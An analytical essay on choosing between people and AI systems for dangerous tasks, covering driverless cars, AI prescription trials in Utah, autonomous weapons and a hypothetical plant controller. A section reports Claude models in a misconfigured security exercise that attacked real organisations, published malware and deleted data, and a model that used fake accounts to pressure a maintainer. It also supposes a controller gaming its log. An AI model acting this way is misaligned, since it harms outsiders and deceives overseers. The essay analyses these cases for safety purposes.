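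Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser (2004) used a money game to study betrayal by people. A player could choose a safe option, which gave her and a stranger 10 units each, or gamble. A good outcome gave both of them 15, and a bad one gave her 8 and the stranger 22. The stranger decided the outcome in one version, and chance decided it in another. Each player stated the lowest probability of a good outcome at which she would gamble.

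By Coleman's rule, a player who stood to gain 5 units or lose 2 should gamble at any probability above 2/7, or about 29%. On average, players required a probability of 32% when chance decided the outcome and 54% when the stranger did. A player who required 54% would refuse to gamble on a stranger who was 50% likely to be fair, although the gamble was worth 11.5 units on average and the safe option only 10.

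Not every experiment has found this aversion. Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning (2012) told players the odds directly and found them at least as willing to gamble on a stranger as on a lottery. The result may therefore depend on how researchers ask the question.

Paying to avoid betrayal can be reasonable, because being cheated is unpleasant in itself and people reasonably pay to avoid other unpleasant experiences. Jason Aimone and Daniel Houser (2012) kept the chance of betrayal the same but varied whether players could find out that their own partner had betrayed them. Players invested about a third less when they could find out. Avoiding betrayal can also be a sensible habit when the odds are unknown, because a person who has betrayed you once may do it again at a worse moment.

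Neither reason justifies choosing the weaker air bag. The participants knew the odds, and a driver killed by the crash is no better off than one killed by the air bag. Some participants may not have believed the risk was only one in 10,000, but it would have had to be about 100 times larger for the weaker air bag to be as safe as the other. Making such a choice for other people is even harder to justify. If the plant's owners rejected the safest controller because it might, very rarely, cause a leak itself by opening the wrong valve, the townspeople would bear the extra risk.

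### When the word matters

Suppose Ryan, Simion and Kelp all knew how often C would fail, what its goal was and who would answer for its mistakes. Ryan would call C reliable, and Simion and Kelp might call it trustworthy. To that extent, they disagree only about the word, because the difference in wording would give none of them a reason to install C where the others wouldn't.

Calling a machine "trustworthy" could still affect how people behave. Ryan worries that it will help companies avoid responsibility for their machines. Dorsch and Deroy recommend using the word only when it means something more than "reliable". Experiments could test whether the word does affect behavior. *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted* argues that developers shouldn't try to gain people's trust, because trust depends partly on things that have little to do with whether a system deserves it. For example,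 a reassuring voice might make the operators trust C more without making it any better at closing a valve.

Some disagreements that look verbal may not be. One, which Robertson (2025) discusses in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, is over whether we can appropriately trust AI systems whose workings nobody can explain. Baron argues that we can if we have good enough evidence from their past performance, and Fan argues that their opacity rules this out. Robertson thinks Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. If Fan's conclusion is only that we shouldn't call our attitude trust, it makes no difference to the plant. If it means we shouldn't depend on such systems when lives are at stake, the owners would have to give up C, or pay for a simpler controller that engineers can explain, even if that one failed more often.

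## Choosing between people and machines for dangerous tasks

Institutions chose people for dangerous work long before anyone could build a machine like Controller C. A surgeon in the United States has to pass written examinations, operate under supervision for about five years and get a licence from a state board. Patients can sue for negligence, and the board can take the licence away. AI developers now take some comparable steps, such as testing a system, releasing it in stages, monitoring it and, to some extent, answering for the harm it does.

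Each of these demands fits some theories of trustworthiness better than others:

| Demand on people | Nearest equivalent for machines | Theory it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | Tests before release | Trustworthiness requires competence, whatever the motive |
| Supervised practice | Staged release | A record under real conditions justifies reliance, as Durán's reliabilism implies |
| Vetting | Audits for hidden goals | Motives help predict conduct that the record doesn't cover |
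| Professional duties, such as putting patients first | Rules about what a system may do and for whom | Trustworthy agents meet their commitments (Hawley) or respond to people's dependence (Jones) |
| Liability and loss of licence | A company that must pay, or withdraw the system | Self-interest keeps agents reliable (Hardin), or wrongdoers must answer to their victims (Strawson) |

Tests for people can be short because examiners already know a lot about people. A learner driver who can merge, park and stop for a pedestrian will almost certainly stop for a fallen tree, though no examiner has checked. A machine might pass the same test and drive into the tree. It therefore needs much longer tests to support the same conclusion, but it can take far more of them.

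Even long tests can miss a lot. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that one Anthropic model's most worrying behaviour appeared only when the company's own staff were using it under monitoring. The institute wants developers to rely less on tests before release and more on staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Doctors at nuclear sites re-examine employees every year for a similar reason.

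People and machines also differ in who checks them. A medical board doesn't need a doctor's permission to publish its findings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's work on behalf of the research organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut parts of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. But a company with a veto could publish only the favourable reviews, which would leave readers in the same position as owners who look only at operators with faultless records.

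The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks liability matters most. His *AI and Trust* (2023) distinguishes trust in a friend's intentions from "social trust", which is confidence that strangers will behave predictably. An airline passenger needn't know the pilot's motives, because the law makes the airline use trained and rested pilots. Schneier wants governments to regulate the companies behind AI systems and require them, like doctors and lawyers, to act in their clients' interests.

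This seems right about who should pay and who should explain. But a fine can worry a company without changing a model it has already released. Liability makes the machine safer only if the company can find the fault and correct it.

### Driverless cars

A sixteen-year-old in California must complete 50 hours of supervised practice and pass a short road test before driving alone. The state doesn't assess whether the teenager cares about pedestrians. A company that wants to run driverless cars there needs a permit to test them with a safety driver, then another to test them without one, and finally a third to offer them to the public. It must also show that it could pay $5 million in damages.

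The state's 2025 draft rules asked for 50,000 miles of testing at each stage. At the human rate in the insurance institute's study, 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, an ordinary driver would average about 0.07 injury crashes over that distance. Completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash is therefore almost no evidence about injury risk. The stages are still useful because they expose common mistakes while someone is there to correct them, and because the state can refuse the next permit.

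The federal government has long let manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and it intervenes mainly after release. Companies must report serious crashes involving automated cars, and the government can press for a recall, as it did over Waymo's school bus fault. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to send a company a notice when one of its automated cars breaks a traffic law.

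Regulators consider the character of the company responsible for a machine, rather than the machine's own. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of one of Cruise's driverless cars. The car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented information about its cars' safety. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 goes further and requires the company responsible for a self-driving car to be "of good repute". The car itself must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, which is a stricter standard than being safer than the average driver.

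This division of labour makes sense because a car has the same few duties on every trip, and a company can count its failures over millions of miles. Regulators therefore have little need for a theory of the car's motives, but they do need the company to count failures honestly and to produce new evidence when it moves its cars onto freeways or changes the software.

### Prescriptions without a prescriber

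In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions. State officials waived the laws that allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says the trial covered 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system asks patients about side effects and changes in their health, then either recommends a renewal or refers the case to a doctor. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled drugs.

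The system was not yet prescribing by itself by the autumn, although people often describe it that way. According to Healthesystems, a doctor has to approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, and doctors will review each decision afterwards for the next 1,000 patients. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, says that doctors were still approving every renewal.

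Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the rest, and Origo reports that doctors thought 69% of those referrals were justified. At these rates, the system would recommend about 720 renewals out of 1,000 requests, and doctors would disagree with about 65 of them. It would refer the other 280, and doctors would consider about 87 of those referrals unnecessary.

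The 65 matter most, because nobody would stop them once the advance review ended. They aren't necessarily errors, since two doctors can also disagree about a renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that the disagreements reported in the early months carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk, and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. But the reviewing doctors work with Doctronic and could block a dangerous renewal before it reached the patient, so the absence of incidents is better evidence of how safe the system and the doctors are together than of how safe the system is alone. Even if all 250 patients came through the first stage without serious harm, the rate of serious harm could still be up to 12 in 1,000 by the rule of three.

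In March, eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the trial. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that the board's head had learned of the trial from the news. The American College of Physicians objected that renewing a prescription can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. This is the argument from discretion again, and it is a good one where the system's questions don't cover the warning sign. The state kept the trial going but removed two drugs from the list.

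Taking part in Utah's programme differs from holding a medical licence, although a doctor quoted by Perrone said the state had in effect given one to something that isn't human. A licence is a state's assurance that a doctor is fit to practise. The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already* quotes the Utah office as saying that taking part doesn't mean the state has "approved, endorsed, certified, or vouched for the product". The patient therefore relies on the company's assurance and the state's promise to monitor the product.

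A second trial in Utah comes closer to letting a machine decide. Since October 2026, an app made by Nolla Health has been writing initial prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels, based on a scan of the patient's face and a medical history. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes a plan in which doctors check the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are sent. For the next 400 patients, the app sends prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them weekly. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

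Suppose the app made a certain mistake in one prescription out of 100. It would make ten such mistakes in 1,000 prescriptions, and checking 10% of them would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one. That is probably good enough for creams whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but it would be a poor way to supervise a system that prescribed blood thinners.

Neither trial requires the system to explain how it works. The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that this needn't matter. His argument runs roughly as follows:

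1. Doctors rightly use some treatments that nobody can fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.
2. Medical theories are often incomplete, so a plausible explanation can lead doctors to use treatments that don't work.
3. Careful testing can show that a treatment works even if nobody knows why.
4. So doctors should prefer an accurate system that nobody can explain to a less accurate one that they can, provided someone has tested it for the job it will do.

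The history of heart drugs supports the second step. Doctors used to give certain drugs after heart attacks because irregular heartbeats were dangerous and the drugs suppressed them. A large trial around 1990 found that two of the drugs made patients more likely to die.

A well-known case shows why a machine's accuracy may not be enough to justify trusting it. In the 1990s researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One program that produced readable rules had learned that asthma lowered the risk. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Using the prediction to decide whom to send home could have killed such patients. The most accurate program was a neural network that nobody could read, and the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same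 thing.

London can answer that nobody had tested the programs for deciding whom to send home, only for predicting deaths under existing care. That is true, but the researchers noticed the difference because they could read one of the rules. Explanations are a poor substitute for testing, but they are useful for finding out what still needs to be tested. In Utah, the 91% measures agreement with doctors, not how many people the renewals helped or harmed, which patients would presumably prefer to know.

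### Weapons that hold fire

A medical system can usually refer a hard case to someone else, but a weapon may not have time to. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) draws on Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman's finding that people use "trust" for two groups of qualities. Performance trust concerns whether someone is capable and reliable, and moral trust concerns whether they are sincere and ethical. Wood argues that a weapon can deserve performance trust without deserving moral trust. It might find and hit enemy vehicles every time but take no account of the civilians next to them.

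Suppose two drones each fly 100 missions, and civilians come too close to the target on ten of them. Drone X hits 98% of its targets whoever is nearby. Drone Y is just as accurate but calls off the attack when it detects civilians. Y gets the right result on about 98 missions, because it hits about 88 targets and calls off ten attacks. X gets the right result on only about 88, although it looks more reliable because it carries out about 98 strikes.

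The example shows that a strike rate is a bad measure of a weapon. It doesn't quite show that a good weapon needs moral qualities, because a motive-neutral account can treat holding fire as one of the weapon's duties and score the weapon on it. Scoring is harder when an attack will kill civilians, which the law of war sometimes permits if their deaths wouldn't be excessive compared with the military advantage. Commanders disagree about such cases, and there is no agreed score on which to train or test a machine. Wood's distinction matters here because someone has to make a moral judgement that no strike rate can replace.

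Wood suggests that soldiers should think of themselves as the machine's handlers, much like dog handlers. A dog handler trains with the dog, learns its limits and is responsible for letting it off the leash. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but it works less well if one soldier has to supervise 50 drones, or if a software update in effect replaces the machine overnight.

Governments have mostly insisted on human judgement without saying how much. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each target. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict, and on those that target people.

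Official statements about nuclear weapons are firmer. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use them. A month later the United States adopted a law stating that AI shouldn't undermine the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear order.

Insisting on human control over nuclear weapons is easy to defend. There is no track record of nuclear wars to test a system on, a mistake would be permanent, and the false alarm Petrov faced showed that a warning system can report an attack with high confidence and be wrong. But a person in the chain helps only if they can doubt the computer's report, as Petrov did. An officer with two minutes, no other source of information and orders to confirm whatever the computer reports would add very little.

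### The models that didn't hold back

A lack of restraint was also the main problem in four incidents that Anthropic examined in September 2026, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The company had given its Claude models a standard kind of security exercise, in which they had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. It told them they had no internet access. Because of a mistake in the set-up they did have it, and in seven runs they attacked real organisations:

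- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library of programs. Fifteen outside computers installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account.
- An unreleased research model broke into a stranger's system, but stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
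- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon an exercise that had become impossible. The command for giving up didn't work, and it went on to break into someone else's machine.

Anthropic judged the models reckless, meaning willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It also found biased reasoning, in which the models explained away signs that the internet was real. It didn't judge them deceptive, because it found no attempt to hide what they had done, no goal beyond the exercise and no cooperation between models.

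The company first said that the models attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated, but it withdrew this explanation after further experiments. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence after only about 1 in 100 of its actions. The researchers then replayed the moment when it committed to the plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It gave up the plan only after receiving a message stating outright that the target was a live machine on the public internet.

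Calling Mythos 5 "not deceptive" means only that the company found no deliberate concealment, not that it found the model sincere. The model admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers called the question private, and in 13% otherwise. Readings of its activations also weakly suggested doubts that it hadn't expressed.

In a separate incident in July, the same model plainly deceived someone while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing it with internet access. AISI (2026) says the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge into accepting it. He refused, and the institute found no real-world harm. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Anthropic called this a severe form of dishonesty. The model lied to complete its exercise and not,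 as far as anyone can tell, to protect a hidden aim.

In these failures, Mythos 5, like Baier's babysitter, lacked competence in the broad sense, which includes knowing where a task ends. It had competence in the narrow sense, since it had the skill to recognise a real system.

Opus 4.7's behavior looks more like a failure of understanding. It recognized that the company was real. When researchers asked whether it had permission, it answered yes 75% of the time, but when they asked who had given it, it answered every time that nobody had. It could follow the reason against the attack but didn't draw the conclusion by itself, and drawing that conclusion is one of the abilities on Hills's list. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed its behavior, but a notice that outsiders had no right of access cut how often it touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%.

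For Mythos 5, motive is the better explanation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that it often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people, so ignorance can't explain the attacks. The goal of finishing the exercise best explains its conduct, and that goal outweighed any concern it had for outsiders. It showed no ill will. In Jones's terms, the fact that other people were depending on it to leave their systems alone wasn't a compelling reason for it to stop.

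The timing of warnings also mattered. According to Infobae, adding a warning about real people to the model's notes before the attack began cut its attack rate from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2% of replays, or 5% with explicit evidence that the people were real. Anthropic found something similar with a reminder of which systems the exercise covered. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% if it came three steps earlier.

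The right remedy depends on the cause of the failure. Better information would be enough for an agent that had made an honest mistake, and a clear rule about permission helped a great deal with Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 probably needed different training. Its developers had left out some training tasks that rewarded a model for accepting that a job couldn't be done, and they now consider this a mistake. When they trained a version with more of these tasks, its reasoning was less biased.

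### What changes the answer

The company's tests before it released Mythos 5 did not reveal behaviour this serious. They had never included a security exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution. The company has since added one, in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so nobody knows how well the 30% applies to the real internet. Waymo's record is better evidence because it comes from the kind of street where its cars now drive.

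The more discretion an agent has, the more it matters that its tests resemble its actual use. An app that can only choose among eight acne creams can surprise people in few ways, but a model with a computer, a goal and 30 hours to reach it can surprise them in more ways than any tester could list.

Whether a failure is reversible depends on who has to recover from it. A death caused by a self-driving car is final for the victim, but the company can withdraw its cars the same day to protect other people, and regulators can learn from the mistake. They would have no such chance after a mistaken nuclear launch, and safety improvements at a plant would count for little after it had poisoned a town. When a first failure could be this severe, a system should not be given the task without evidence, gathered before release, that it can be trusted.

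Usually, only people could gain by defecting. An acne app doesn't want money, but if the company behind it earned more when the app prescribed more, the company would face the same temptation as the surgeon, and vetting the app would not reveal it. A trained system can also have something like a stake of its own, as C would if it had learned to produce the right log entry.

Every one of these problems gets larger when many copies of the same system are in use. In all four runs in the Opus 4.7 incident, the model mistook the same real company for the fictional one. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request to remote staff for confirmation. So many cars sent requests at once that some blocked junctions while they waited.

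Suppose 100 plants in a region each have a 1% chance of a gas release next year. If each has its own operator and the failures are independent, the region can expect about one release, and more than five would be very unlikely. If all 100 use the same controller with the same hidden fault, there might be a 99% chance of no release and a 1% chance of 100 releases on one night. The average number of releases is the same, but hospitals that could treat the victims of one release couldn't cope with 100 at once.

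### Deciding about the shutdown

The owners can now put numbers on their choice, although they will have to invent some of them. Call an emergency *unfamiliar* if it is unlike anything in C's tests, such as a flood that reaches the instruments during a power cut. Suppose that simulations and drills suggest the following failure rates, where a failure means that nobody shuts the plant down in time:

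| | Familiar emergency | Unfamiliar emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Controller C | 1 in 1,000 | 500 in 1,000 |
| Human operator | 20 in 1,000 | 200 in 1,000 |

If u is the share of emergencies that are unfamiliar, the overall failure rates are:

C: 0.001(1 − u) + 0.5u

Operator: 0.02(1 − u) + 0.2u

A standard plant uses the same process as hundreds of others, and engineers have studied their accidents for decades. They think 1% of emergencies would be unfamiliar. In 1,000 emergencies, C would fail about 6 times and the operator about 22 times. The owners should choose C. It would be hard to justify about 16 extra releases to the town on the grounds that the operator has a conscience.

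Now suppose the plant uses a process that nobody has run before, and the engineers think 10% of emergencies would be unfamiliar. C would fail in about 51 of every 1,000 emergencies and the operator in about 38. The owners should choose the operator, even though C is still 20 times less likely to fail in every simulated emergency.

The two rates are equal when u is about 6%, so the owners most need to know whether u is above or below that. They can't estimate u from C's test results, because the tests include only emergencies that somebody thought of. They could instead collect reports of real emergencies at similar plants and count how many were of a kind missing from C's tests. If they collected about 50 reports and found no emergencies of that kind, they could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that u is below 6%. The owners of the new plant don't have these reports, which is itself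 a reason for caution.

C's goal could reverse the first decision. If C has learned to make the log show a closed valve, it will fail whenever the log shows one but the valve is open. If that happens in one emergency out of ten, the operator would be the better choice when the chance that C has the wrong goal is above about 16%. It would be well worth training two copies of C to believe different things about its scorer and seeing which of them stops the gas.

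An operator's motive could reverse the second decision in the same way. Suppose one emergency in five would expose something the operator wants to hide, such as months of skipped safety checks, and that an opportunist would then delay the shutdown. If more than about one in 15 of the available operators were opportunists, C would be the safer choice even at the new plant. If drills show that A and B are equally skilled, the owners should choose B for B's concern for the town, provided they have evidence of that concern beyond what B says. If A is clearly better in drills, they could hire A, pay the bonus whether or not the plant shuts down, and have someone else inspect the safety checks.

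Needless shutdowns could also change the first decision. Suppose a release is 1,000 times as bad as a needless shutdown, and the plant has a real emergency once in five years, as it did during A's career. C's advantage at the standard plant would then offset the harm of about three needless shutdowns a year. If C caused four more a year than the operator would, the owners should keep the operator or adjust C.

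They may not have to choose one, because they could let either C or the operator shut the plant down, with neither able to stop the other from doing so. At the new plant, both would fail about 10 times in 1,000 if their failures within each kind of emergency were independent. The failures wouldn't be fully independent, because both read some of the same instruments, and an operator who has watched C work perfectly for three years may stop paying attention. Even so, the pair would do better than the operator alone unless the operator also failed in about three-quarters of the emergencies that C missed. Needless shutdowns would be more common, since either of them could cause one.
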